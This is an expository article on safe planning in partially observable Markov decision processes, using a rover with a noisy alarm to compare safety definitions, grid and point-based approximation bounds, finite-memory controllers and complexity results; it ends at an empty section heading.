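# Safe planning in belief space without discretising the belief

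## Hidden states, beliefs and what "safe" can mean

Safe planning under partial observability is the problem of choosing actions for a machine that must avoid certain situations but cannot directly observe which situation it is in. A rover's sensors may not show whether the ground ahead will bear its weight. A collision-avoidance system has only noisy measurements of another aircraft's position, and the operator of an underground carbon dioxide store has only a few measurements. In each case the decision is based on a belief, a probability distribution over the situations the machine might be in. Probabilities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs. A common way to make the calculations finite is to round every belief to the nearest point of a grid, which is called discretisation. The alternative is to apply the safety condition to the exact belief. The resulting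 guarantee depends on how beliefs change from step to step and on which of several meanings of "safe" the designer uses.

### How a belief changes

The standard model for these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations and two tables of probabilities. The transition probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ takes the system from state $s$ to state $s'$. The observation probability $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the chance of observing $o$ after action $a$ takes the system to $s'$. A reward or cost for each state and action, and a starting belief $b_0$, complete the model. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, describes a POMDP as a controlled hidden Markov model, in which a state changes by chance, a noisy sensor measures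 it, and a decision-maker's actions influence the state changes, the sensor or both.

At each step, the machine acts, the hidden state changes, and the machine receives an observation and revises its belief. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) derives this revision from Bayes' rule as a single formula. Splitting the formula in two helps when reasoning about safety.

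The first half is prediction. Before the observation arrives, the machine has only its old belief $b$ and its action $a$ to work with. Its probability of now being in $s'$ is a sum over all the states it could have come from:

$$b^-(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

This is the predicted belief. Then comes correction. When the machine observes $o$, it multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the chance that this state would produce $o$, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

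$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\, b^-(s')}{\sum_{x} O(o \mid x, a)\, b^-(x)}$$

This is the posterior belief. The denominator is the overall probability of observing $o$, which is worth keeping because it gives the frequency of each posterior.

On a real robot, prediction and measurement updates often run at different rates. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) models robots that move continuously but receive measurements only at intervals (five a second in one of its simulations). Between measurements, only prediction changes the belief, so a safety check that covered only posterior beliefs, those just after a measurement, would not cover the time in between.

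### A rover with an unreliable alarm

A small example shows most of the difficulties. A rover is in one of two states, safe or unsafe. The action "advance" moves it from safe to unsafe with probability 0.04, and once unsafe it stays unsafe. After each advance, an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the rover is unsafe and 0.1 if it is safe. Krishnamurthy's tutorial has a similar toy problem, in which a machine wears out with some probability and stays worn until someone replaces it, and the quality of its products is a noisy sign of its condition.

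Suppose the rover starts out certain that it is safe, and advances once. The predicted probability of being unsafe is 0.04. For the posteriors, it is easiest to imagine 1,000 such rovers and count the average outcomes:

| | Rover unsafe | Rover safe | Total | Probability of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 36 | 96 | 132 | 36/132 ≈ 0.273 |
| Silence | 4 | 864 | 868 | 4/868 ≈ 0.0046 |
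| All rovers | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 0.04 |

A rover that receives an alarm is still probably safe, even though the alarm is right nine times out of ten in either state, because safe rovers so outnumber unsafe ones that most alarms are false. The bottom row is the average of the two rows above it, weighted by the probability of each observation: 0.132 × 0.273 + 0.868 × 0.0046 = 0.04. In general, the weighted average of the possible posteriors equals the predicted belief.

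If the rover advances twice and receives one alarm and one silence, the probability that it is unsafe at the end depends on their order. The probability is about 0.046 if the alarm came first and about 0.295 if the silence came first, so a count of alarms loses relevant information. The order matters because the unsafe state is permanent. A rover that was unsafe at the first alarm would still be unsafe at the second step and would very likely set off the alarm again, so a silence there is strong evidence that the first alarm was false. A silence before the alarm does not provide such strong evidence that the alarm was false.

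The belief keeps all the information from the history that is relevant to planning. The machine computes the next belief from only the current belief, the action and the new observation, because in a POMDP the next state depends only on the present state and action. The expected cost of an action is an average over the current belief, so two histories that end in the same belief have the same prospects from then on. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. *The Wasserstein Believer* (2023) credits the belief to Åström (1965) and its sufficiency for maximising reward to Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). As Krishnamurthy notes, the practical advantage is that the belief keeps the same number of entries while the record of actions and observations grows with every step.

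### The space of beliefs

For a system with $n$ states, a belief is a list of $n$ non-negative numbers that sum to one. Since the last number follows from the others, beliefs fill a shape with $n-1$ dimensions, called the belief simplex. The rover has two states, so its simplex is a line segment from "certainly safe" to "certainly unsafe". With three states the simplex is a triangle, and with four it is a tetrahedron. The corners are the beliefs that give one state probability one.

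The machine cannot observe its state directly, but it can always track its belief, at least when the model is right and the update is computable. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to a fully observed decision process whose states are beliefs. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this equivalence brings no computational advantage by itself. It does, in principle, make the methods for fully observed systems available, including the safety methods of control theory.

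Planning over beliefs means handling a continuum of states. For the standard problem of minimising expected cost over a fixed number of steps, Sondik showed that the best achievable cost is a piecewise linear function of the belief, so a finite list of vectors describes it exactly. The list can grow very quickly. With two actions and two observations, and without pruning useless vectors, one vector at the final step becomes 2, then 8, then 128, then 32,768 after four steps of backward calculation. This growth makes approximation attractive even in problems that look tiny.

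### What a designer can require

The strictest requirement is almost-sure safety, which means that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state must be zero. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) also requires the machine to reach its goal with probability one. The paper uses the fact that requirements of this kind depend only on the belief support, the set of states to which the belief gives non-zero probability, and not on how large the probabilities are. If one belief admits a policy that meets the requirement, so does every belief with the same support.

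Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) stress an advantage of this approach in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*: a designer who wants almost-sure safety needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and accurate probabilities are hard to obtain. Another advantage is that there are only finitely many supports, although the number roughly doubles with each extra state and passes a billion at thirty states. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) similarly defines the belief as the set of states that a safe run could have reached given the history. The aim there is to keep the system safe up to a fixed horizon.

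However, almost-sure safety is useless for the rover, because one advance puts "unsafe" into the support and no later observation can remove it. The only acceptable plan is never to advance, and this would hold even if the danger were one in a billion instead of 0.04. Machines with noisy sensors on uncertain ground usually need a requirement that tolerates some risk.

One option is the constrained POMDP, which attaches costs to bad events and seeks a policy that maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost from the starting belief below a threshold. Its weakness is that expected cost doesn't distinguish rare, severe events from frequent, minor ones. A plan with a 5% chance of a cost of 10 has the same expected cost, 0.5, as a plan with a 50% chance of a cost of 1. If 10 stands for a lost rover and 1 for a scratched panel, hardly anyone would consider the two plans equally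 safe.

A less obvious weakness is that a policy can meet a limit on expected cost on average but exceed it after a particular observation. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover that must choose between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, while tunnel B is certainly clear. Driving over rocks incurs a cost of 10, and the limit on expected cost is 5. A sensor reports the terrain in A correctly 80% of the time. If it reports rocks, the rover believes with probability 0.8 that A is rocky, so the expected cost of entering is 8, which is over the limit. The optimal policy of the constrained POMDP still enters A, even though B is open. The sensor reports clear ground half of the time, and the expected cost is then only 2, so the average over both reports is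 exactly 5 and the policy meets the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and attribute it to the formulation rather than to any particular algorithm.

Their remedy is to impose the limit again after every possible history, counting the expected cost incurred so far. The machine therefore has to remember that cost as well as the belief, which is a small exception to the rule that the belief is all it needs. The belief is enough to predict the future, but it doesn't record how much of the budget has been used.

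A chance constraint limits the probability of failure instead of the expected cost, and the designer defines what counts as a failure. Which of the two plans above is safer depends on that definition. If only the cost of 10 is a failure, the first plan fails 5% of the time and the second never fails. If any cost is a failure, the second plan fails ten times as often as the first. In *RAO*, Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) worked out how to calculate the probability of failure in a POMDP, which they called execution risk. In *ConstrainedZero*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues define it as the probability that any state and action from the present belief onwards belongs to a set of failures, and they apply the constraint to aircraft collision avoidance and carbon storage. They argue that chance constraints are intuitive because industries such as aviation already state their requirements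 as target failure probabilities. The designer also no longer has to guess how much reward to deduct for a crash.

A chance constraint usually limits the probability of reaching a bad state. It can also limit the probability of a bad total outcome, as when a gambler wants to keep losses below a given amount with probability 0.9. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) studies this second problem and distinguishes it from the first, since a run can avoid every forbidden state and still lose too much in total.

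A further possibility is to limit the belief itself, moment by moment. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues require that the total probability which the belief gives to unsafe states stay at or below a constant $\lambda$ at every time:

$$\sum_{s \text{ unsafe}} b_t(s) \le \lambda \quad \text{for all } t$$

The beliefs that satisfy the inequality form a safe belief set. For the rover, with $\lambda = 0.05$, this set is the first twentieth of the line segment. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) allows more general shapes by describing the safe set with a function $h$ that is non-negative on safe beliefs and negative elsewhere. The paper applies $h$ to the joint belief of a team, which is a single distribution over the combined state of all its members. The simplest choice for the rover is $h(b) = 0.05 - b(\text{unsafe})$,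 which equals 0.01 for the predicted belief, about 0.045 after silence and about −0.223 after an alarm.

The words "for all $t$" in such a limit mean that the probability of being unsafe is small at each single moment, which is a pointwise guarantee. A mission guarantee bounds the probability of being unsafe at any moment of the whole run, and Vahs and colleagues warn against confusing the two. A variant of the rover that recovers after each step and then faces a fresh 4% risk satisfies a pointwise limit of 5% indefinitely, but its chance of at least one unsafe moment in ten steps is about 34%. If the unsafe state is permanent, the two guarantees coincide for probabilities computed in advance, because a rover that is unsafe at any time is still unsafe at the end. They can differ again when the limit applies to beliefs that observations keep revising. The execution risk of Moss and colleagues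 covers the rest of the run, so their kind of chance constraint is a mission guarantee.

### Safe states and safe beliefs

Some of these requirements concern where the machine is, and others concern what it has reason to believe. The table of 1,000 rovers shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the probability of being unsafe must not exceed 5%. The 868 rovers that hear silence all hold a belief well inside the safe set, but 4 of them are unsafe. The 132 that hear the alarm all hold a belief far outside it, but 96 of them are safe. The beliefs in both groups are correct, and a correct probability of 0.0046 still means that the bad case sometimes happens.

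A limit on every posterior is the stronger condition. If the probability of being unsafe is at most 5% whatever the machine observes, then it is at most 5% on average too. The converse fails. Before it moves, the rover can advance once within a 5% chance constraint, since its overall risk is 4%, but with probability 0.132 it will find itself with a posterior of 0.273. (At a limit of zero the distinction disappears, because non-negative numbers average to zero only if each of them with any weight is zero. Almost-sure safety is for that reason a condition on states and on beliefs at once.)

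Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, regard this averaging as a defect of chance constraints. In their example, three observations are equally likely, and the probabilities of being safe after them are 0.1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.7, so a constraint that requires 0.7 accepts the action, even though one of the three observations leaves the machine with a 90% chance of being unsafe. They propose a constraint with two settings: how safe each posterior belief must be, and in what share of possible futures every posterior must be that safe. If the share is 100%, their constraint rejects the action in the example. If the rover's designer requires each posterior to be at least 95% safe, a single advance passes when this must hold in 85% of futures and fails when it must hold in 90%.

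Their framework also covers safety limits that cannot be expressed as a probability of failure. A limit on that probability treats a belief with a 4% chance of grazing an obstacle the same as one with a 4% chance of driving straight into it. Zhitnikov and Indelman suggest using the conditional value at risk of the distance by which the machine strays out of the safe region, which is the average of that distance over the worst few per cent of cases. This measure gives a small chance of a deep intrusion more weight than the same chance of a shallow one.

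The example with three observations makes the case for limits on posteriors look clearer than it is. One argument for them is that the machine can check only its belief while it runs. It can compute $h(b)$ at every step, but it cannot check whether it is in fact safe. However, an alarm signals existing danger, sometimes falsely, without creating any. With the alarm unplugged, the rover's belief that it is unsafe would always be 0.04 after one advance, within the 5% limit, although it would be unsafe just as often as before. Taken alone, a limit on posteriors can therefore make a machine that receives no observations look better than one that does. Observations are useful because they give the rover the chance to act differently afterwards. If the alarm is connected and stays silent, the predicted probability of being unsafe after a second advance is about 0.044, which is within the limit,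 compared with 0.078 for the rover without an alarm.

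## What grids and finite memory do to a safety guarantee

The risk of failure under a given policy is often easy to calculate. The minimal risk, the lowest that any policy could achieve, is much harder to find, and planners usually approximate it. How an approximation affects a safety guarantee depends on which of these two risks it distorts and whether it overestimates or underestimates that risk.

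### The cost of an exact answer

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that when a run may last indefinitely, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold. Many safety questions have this form, such as whether some policy gets a rover across a crater with probability above 0.95. An algorithm may settle this for a particular rover, but for some rovers it will run forever or stop without an answer.

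Fixing the number of steps makes the question decidable, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that it is then PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Researchers generally expect such problems to need exponential time. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, note that planning stays this hard even if the transition probabilities never change and the observations contain no noise. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, cite proofs that, with rewards between 0 and 1, even approximating the best achievable value to within a constant error is PSPACE-hard.

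The worst cases are unusual, though. Golowich and colleagues point out that in the simpler of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's constructions, the machine receives no information about its hidden state. Most real machines have sensors that give them some information about it, which leaves room for approximations with provable properties.

### Rounding and interpolation on a grid

A regular grid of resolution $M$ consists of the beliefs in which every probability is a multiple of $1/M$. For $n$ states, the number of such beliefs is

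$$\binom{M+n-1}{n-1}$$

With $M = 10$, this gives 92,378 points for 10 states and 20,030,010 for 20. A joint belief over three robots with ten possible positions each covers 1,000 joint states and needs about $3 \times 10^{23}$ points at the same resolution.

A resolution of 10 is also coarse for safety work. The rover's 5% limit falls between the grid points 0 and 0.1, so the only grid point in its safe belief set is complete certainty. A designer who cares about risks of one in a thousand needs around $M = 1{,}000$, which gives about $3 \times 10^{21}$ points for only 10 states.

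Rounding to the nearest grid point can hide a risk completely. Suppose the rover's alarm is unplugged and its planner rounds every belief to the nearest tenth. One advance raises the probability of being unsafe from 0 to 0.04, which the planner rounds back to 0. Every later advance starts from 0 again, so after ten advances the planner's estimate is still 0, while the true probability is about 0.335.

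The usual remedy is interpolation, which Lovejoy introduced in 1991 and Hauskrecht analysed in 2000. The planner stores values only at the grid points. It writes any other belief as a weighted average of nearby grid points and takes the same weighted average of their values. The belief 0.04 lies two fifths of the way from 0 to 0.1, so its value is 0.6 times the value at 0 plus 0.4 times the value at 0.1, and the 4% is no longer lost.

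Interpolation still makes an error, but the direction of the error is known. Take any fixed plan $\pi$, meaning a rule that chooses actions from the observations so far. If $r_\pi(s)$ is its risk when the true starting state is $s$, its risk from belief $b$ is $\sum_s b(s)\, r_\pi(s)$, which is linear in $b$. The minimal risk $r^*(b)$ is the smallest of these linear functions at each belief, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. A concave function never lies below the straight line between two of its points. So if $b$ is the average of grid points $g_i$ with weights $w_i$, then

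$$r^*(b) \ge \sum_i w_i\, r^*(g_i)$$

The right-hand side is the interpolated value. Interpolation therefore understates the minimal risk, or at best gets it exactly right.

A two-state example shows how much interpolating on a grid can underestimate risk. A rover must enter one of two tunnels, exactly one of which is blocked, and $b$ is the probability that the left one is blocked. Going left fails with probability $b$ and going right with probability $1-b$, so the minimal risk is $\min(b, 1-b)$. On a grid with points at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the stored risks are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. At $b = 1/2$ the planner averages the two middle values and gets 1/3, but the true risk is 1/2 because the tunnels are equally likely to be blocked. With a risk limit of 0.4, the planner would accept a plan that fails with probability 1/2.

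The error arises because interpolation treats the rover as having information it doesn't have. Averaging the values at 1/3 and 2/3 assumes that the rover will learn which of these two beliefs is right before it chooses. With either belief, it could choose a tunnel that is open with probability 2/3. The error at $b = 1/2$ is $1/(2M)$ for odd $M$, so it shrinks as the grid gets finer, and it is zero for even $M$ because the grid then contains the point 1/2.

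If the values for the next step are exact or too low, so are the values computed from them for the current step, and interpolation can only lower those further. A planner that interpolates therefore produces a lower bound on the minimal risk, however many steps it plans over. If this bound is 7% and the limit is 5%, it proves that no policy meets the requirement, but a bound below the limit doesn't prove that a given policy is safe.

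### Point-based methods and discounting

A machine can reach only some beliefs from its starting belief, so most of the belief simplex is irrelevant to it. Point-based value iteration, which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced in 2003, therefore samples reachable beliefs and finds a good plan for each one. It stores each plan as a vector that lists the plan's value in each possible true state. To evaluate a new belief, it averages each vector's entries, weighted by the belief's probabilities, and takes the highest average.

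These vectors give an upper bound on the minimal risk, whereas interpolation errs in the other direction. Each vector describes a plan that the machine could carry out, as long as the calculation starts from a real policy, such as always taking the same action. The best of these plans may not be the best possible one, so its risk may be above the minimum.

The designer needs a convergence result to know that the bound is also close. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, by Ahmadi and colleagues, summarises the conditions for the result by Pineau and co-authors: the planner must discount later rewards, and the samples must be close together and cover the whole reachable part of the belief space. At a belief between samples, the planner uses a plan designed for a neighbour, and the loss grows with the distance to that neighbour. Close spacing therefore limits the loss, but only in regions that have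 samples. Every backward step adds a loss of at most some amount $e$. With a discount factor $\beta$ below 1, the losses add up to at most $e(1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots) = e/(1-\beta)$. This is $20e$ for $\beta = 0.95$ and $1{,}000e$ for $\beta = 0.999$, and there is no limit for $\beta = 1$.

Covering the reachable beliefs is hard in practice because, as Ahmadi and colleagues stress, nobody knows in advance which beliefs are reachable. For safety, the discounting condition is more serious. A crash at step 50 is as bad as a crash at step 1, but with $\beta = 0.95$ a discounted calculation gives the crash at step 50 less than 8% of its full weight.

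Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, measured how discounting affects the computed probability of reaching a target. They ran SARSOP, a point-based planner that computes lower and upper bounds on the discounted value, on a navigation benchmark called Grid-av 20, where the best achievable probability is between 0.782 and 0.783. With a discount factor of 0.95, SARSOP's bounds were 0.028 and 0.049. With 0.99 they were 0.332 and 0.38, and with 0.999 they were 0.709 and 0.721. All three upper bounds on the discounted value are below the best achievable probability, so they are not upper bounds on that probability.

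Moving the discount factor still closer to 1 works on some problems but not others. At 0.99999, SARSOP came within about 0.001 of the true value on Grid-av 20. On the Refuel6 benchmark, the same setting gave a lower bound of 0.20 and an upper bound of 0.98, where the true value is 0.672. Ho and colleagues attribute such failures to loops. The search follows the action that looks most promising, and if that action can lead back to the same belief, the search may repeat the loop indefinitely.

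### Bounds from both sides

Interpolation and undiscounted point-based vectors have errors in known directions, so it is clear whether each gives an upper or a lower bound on the probability of meeting a safety requirement. If a planner computes both an upper and a lower bound, the minimal risk must lie between them. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that this direction is unclear for approximate planners in general, but their criticism is fair only for rounding and for discounted figures read as probabilities.

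Norman, Parker and Zou did this with a grid in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (2015), four years before Ahmadi and colleagues wrote. They built the method into PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, and applied it to problems in computer security and task scheduling. They showed how to compute a lower and an upper bound, but could not promise to close the gap between them because the underlying problem is undecidable. Bork and co-authors later took a different approach. Their planner explores beliefs outwards from the starting belief and, where it stops, uses a value known to be too low or too high.

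Ho and colleagues adapted point-based search to undiscounted problems. Their algorithm works with the probability of success, so the directions are reversed and real plans give the lower bound. The upper bound starts from the machine's probability of success if it could observe its state, which is never lower than the probability it can achieve without observing it. The algorithm explores beliefs where the two bounds are far apart and updates both bounds.

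Loops can keep the upper bound too high. Suppose a rover can wait, which leaves its belief unchanged, or go, which reaches the target with probability 0.6. If the upper bound for its present belief starts at 1, the update takes the larger of 1 for waiting and 0.6 for going. The bound stays at 1 however often the planner repeats the update, although waiting forever never reaches the target. Ho and colleagues solve this by periodically resetting the upper values of all explored beliefs to their lower bounds and keeping the upper values only at the unexplored edge. If the rover's lower bound is 0, the update after a reset gives 0.6, and further updates leave it there.

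They compared the methods on standard benchmarks, with a two-hour limit. The table shows bounds on the best achievable probability of reaching the target and, in brackets, the number of beliefs each method used. A few figures for Bork and co-authors come from earlier publications.

| Benchmark | Grid of Norman and colleagues | Upper bound of Bork and co-authors | Search of Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
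| Nrp8 | 0.125 to 0.189 (735,000) | 0.125 (50) | 0.125 to 0.125 (32) |
| Crypt4 | 0.33 to 0.77 (312,000) | 0.33 (560) | 0.33 to 0.33 (480) |
| Grid-av 4 | 0.21 to 1.0 (15) | 0.984 (125,000) | 0.928 to 0.928 (194) |
| Grid-av 20 | no result | 1.0 (75,000) | 0.782 to 0.783 (12,000) |
| Refuel8 | no result | 0.509 (11 million) | 0.445 to 0.446 (3,700) |
| Drone 4-1 | no result | 0.942 (14 million) | 0.884 to 0.957 (51,000) |
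| Refuel20 | no result | 0.999 (177,000) | 0.328 to 0.999 (32,000) |

The grid's upper bounds are too high, as expected from the concavity argument. On Grid-av 4, a designer who looked only at the upper bound would conclude that a risk-free policy might exist, when every policy fails at least 7.2% of the time. The grid method also gives a lower bound of 0.21, which shows that the true value could still lie anywhere in a wide range, so the result is sound but hardly useful.

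The gap between two bounds can be narrow enough to decide one safety requirement but too wide to decide another. On Drone 4-1, the bounds of Ho and colleagues put the minimal risk of missing the target between 4.3% and 11.6%, so a limit of 12% is achievable and a limit of 4% is not, but a limit of 5% remains undecided. Bork and co-authors show that the success probability is at most 0.942, which means the risk is at least 5.8% and the 5% limit is not achievable. Results from different methods can be combined like this only if they are sound bounds, not figures with errors in unknown directions.

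On Refuel20 the gap hardly closed. Ho and colleagues prove that their lower bound approaches the true value if some optimal policy needs only finite memory. They have no such proof for the upper bound, and they note that in some problems it never converges, because lowering it would take infinitely many beliefs. They connect this with undecidability. So the complaint of Ahmadi and colleagues holds in a weaker form. A careful method always gives the direction of the error, but the error may remain too large to decide anything.

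All these bounds apply to a whole run and don't show whether each posterior along the way stays in a safe belief set. The machine can check each posterior during the run without a grid, even if its planner used one.

### Controllers with finite memory

A finite-state controller uses a finite number of memory states instead of tracking a belief. It chooses its action according to the current memory state and moves to another when it receives an observation. In their paper on multi-robot teams, Ahmadi and colleagues mention both these controllers and discretisation as reasons why safety assurances are hard to give.

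For a given finite-memory controller, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state can be computed by solving a system of linear equations. This works because the hidden state and the memory state, taken as a pair, form a Markov chain: the probabilities for the next pair depend only on the current pair. With 1,000 hidden states and 50 memory states there are 50,000 equations, which a computer can routinely solve. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* also notes that the analysis reduces to a linear system when the policy is fixed and the state space is finite.

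The rover makes a small example. Let its controller have two memory states, "go" and "stopped". It advances until the first alarm and then stops for good. Let $r$ be the probability that a rover which is now safe and in "go" ever becomes unsafe. The next advance makes it unsafe with probability 0.04. Otherwise it stays safe, and with probability 0.9 there is no false alarm and it carries on from the same position as before. Hence

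$$r = 0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.9 \times r$$

which gives $r = 0.04/0.136 \approx 0.294$. No grid or sampling enters the calculation, and the only assumption is that the model is right. It also doesn't matter how the designer found the controller. A guess, a neural network or a crude grid could have produced it, and the risk would be just as exact.

A controller with finite memory cannot distinguish some situations that differ in risk. One that only counts alarms is in the same memory state after one alarm in two advances, whether the alarm came first (a risk of 0.046) or second (0.295). Averaged over the two orders, its probability of being unsafe is 0.189, which is correct but exceeds a 5% limit. A rover that tracked its belief would classify the alarm-first case as within that limit, but the counting rover must treat both orders as too dangerous.

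A designer who searches among small controllers may fail to find a safe one even though a safe policy exists. More memory helps, but the best policy may need infinitely many memory states. Dobson and colleagues cite a proof by Mundhenk and co-authors that it is NP-hard to find even the best memoryless policy, which looks only at the latest observation. If a search finds no safe controller, the designer therefore can't tell whether the requirement is impossible or the search was too narrow.

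In experiments by Ho and colleagues, searching directly for small controllers worked well on some benchmarks and badly on others. The search tool was PAYNT, by Andriushchenko and co-authors. On Rocks12 it found a controller with the optimal success probability of 0.75 in under six seconds, while the lower bound of Bork and co-authors was 0.63 after twenty minutes and two million beliefs. On Grid-av 20, PAYNT's best controller after about nineteen minutes succeeded with probability 0.524, too low for a designer who required 0.7, although at least 0.782 is achievable. On Drone 4-1 the best guaranteed success probability, 0.890, came from SAYNT, a hybrid in which a controller search and a belief search improve each other's results. These results suggest using a controller for the guarantee, and an upper bound on success computed over beliefs to find out how much a better policy could still gain.

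### Remembering only the recent past

A simple kind of finite memory keeps only the last $L$ actions and observations. The controller can compute a belief from them, but it has to assume some belief for the start of the window, for example that all states are equally likely. The accuracy of the computed belief depends on how quickly updates shrink the error from a wrong starting belief, a property called filter stability.

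When the alarm works, an error in the rover's starting probability soon has little effect. Suppose the rover starts out certainly safe and the alarm stays silent. Its true probability of being unsafe is 0.0046 after one advance, 0.0051 after two and 0.0052 after three. If the rover wrongly assumes a starting probability of 0.5, the same observations give 0.107, 0.018 and 0.0067. With the alarm unplugged, the true probability after three advances is 0.115, while the rover that starts from 0.5 arrives at 0.558.

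Mathematicians have proved filter stability under two kinds of assumption. One concerns the transitions. Kara and Yüksel showed that policies with a short window are nearly optimal if the system mixes strongly, which roughly means that chance soon blurs the difference between starting states. Golowich and colleagues object that this must hold for every action, and that designers can rarely change how the world moves. They can often buy a better sensor, so the paper makes its assumption about observations instead. For any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$, the resulting distributions of observations must differ by at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the difference between the beliefs:

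$$\lVert O b - O b' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

Here $O b$ is the distribution of observations when the state follows $b$, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences. The rover's alarm has $\gamma = 0.8$, and an unplugged alarm has $\gamma = 0$. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\gamma = 0.5$.

Under this condition, Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected error from a wrong starting belief shrinks exponentially with the length of the window. A window whose length grows only logarithmically with the problem's size and $1/\varepsilon$ is therefore enough for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The planning time is quasipolynomial, growing faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

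The theorem bounds the error only on average over the observations that the machine may receive, so after an unlikely sequence the belief computed from the window can still be badly wrong. It therefore supports a bound on the overall risk better than a bound on every posterior. The theorem also guarantees only very slow forgetting. In the proof, the error measure shrinks per step by a factor of $1 - \gamma^4/2^{40}$, so for $\gamma = 0.5$ it would take about $10^{13}$ steps to fall noticeably. The rover example suggests that real forgetting is much faster, but the theorem doesn't give an engineer a usable window length.

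Dobson and colleagues found a weaker condition that doesn't require filter stability. They require a decoder, a rule for guessing the state from a single observation, that is right with probability at least $\rho$ whatever the true state is. For the rover, "unsafe if the alarm sounds, safe otherwise" is such a decoder with $\rho = 0.9$. The probability that it is wrong three times in a row is 0.001, so at least one of the last few guesses was almost certainly correct. If the planner could identify which one, it could compute the exact belief from that point on and ignore everything earlier.

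The planner doesn't know which guess was correct, so it keeps a probability distribution over when the latest correct guess was made. This distribution lies in a simplex whose dimension depends on the window's length and not on the number of hidden states. The planner then puts a grid on this much smaller simplex. The total time is again quasipolynomial for any fixed $\rho$, so a grid can avoid exponential size if the designer chooses carefully what to discretise.

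The new condition is also easier to check. Linear programming can efficiently find the best $\rho$ for a given sensor, whereas finding the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard in the worst case. Dobson and colleagues show that every sensor with a positive $\gamma$ has a decoder with $\rho$ of at least a constant times $\gamma^2$. A positive $\rho$ does not guarantee a positive $\gamma$, because $\gamma$ can be positive only if there are at least as many possible observations as states.

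Both papers attach rewards to observations, so applying them to the risk of a whole run requires a small adjustment. The designer can model failure as a permanent state with its own observation. A real machine may not detect that it has failed, but this doesn't affect the calculation, because nothing the machine does after a failure can change the outcome. It can act as if it had not failed yet.

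### Hardness after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Golowich and colleagues also argued that quasipolynomial time is close to the best possible, but their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in $n$, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found. OpenAI refuted it independently in the same month.

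The proof by Golowich and colleagues turns a 3-SAT formula into a planning problem. The machine sets the variables block by block, while the system secretly picks a clause and checks whether the settings satisfy it. Each observation reveals the whole hidden state with probability $\gamma$ and is otherwise random. If the formula has no solution, a machine that gets no useful observation during a trial may pick settings that violate the hidden clause. The construction repeats the trial many times to make such a failure likely, and for constant $\gamma$ the planning problem has a size $K$ of roughly $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, ignoring constants in the exponent. A planner with a running time of $K^{o(\log K)}$ would then solve 3-SAT in time $2^{o(n)}$. This would be impossible under the exponential time hypothesis, but such algorithms now exist, so the proof no longer rules out such a planner. In November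 2026, Dobson and colleagues still cited the lower bound in its conditional form, which remains true.

This does not make fast planners likely. Lance Fortnow notes in his Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. The same construction also gives a weaker result that still holds, which is that a planner running in time polynomial in $K$ would solve 3-SAT in time $2^{O(\sqrt{n})}$. Fortnow gives the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm as about $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, which is far greater than $\sqrt{n}$ for large $n$. A polynomial-time planner for POMDPs with informative sensors would therefore be a much bigger advance on 3-SAT than the one that refuted the hypothesis.

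The older results still hold, because neither the undecidability of planning over unlimited runs nor the PSPACE-hardness of planning over limited ones relies on the hypothesis. The refutation also does not speed up any planner in use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

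## Barrier functions on the joint belief of a team

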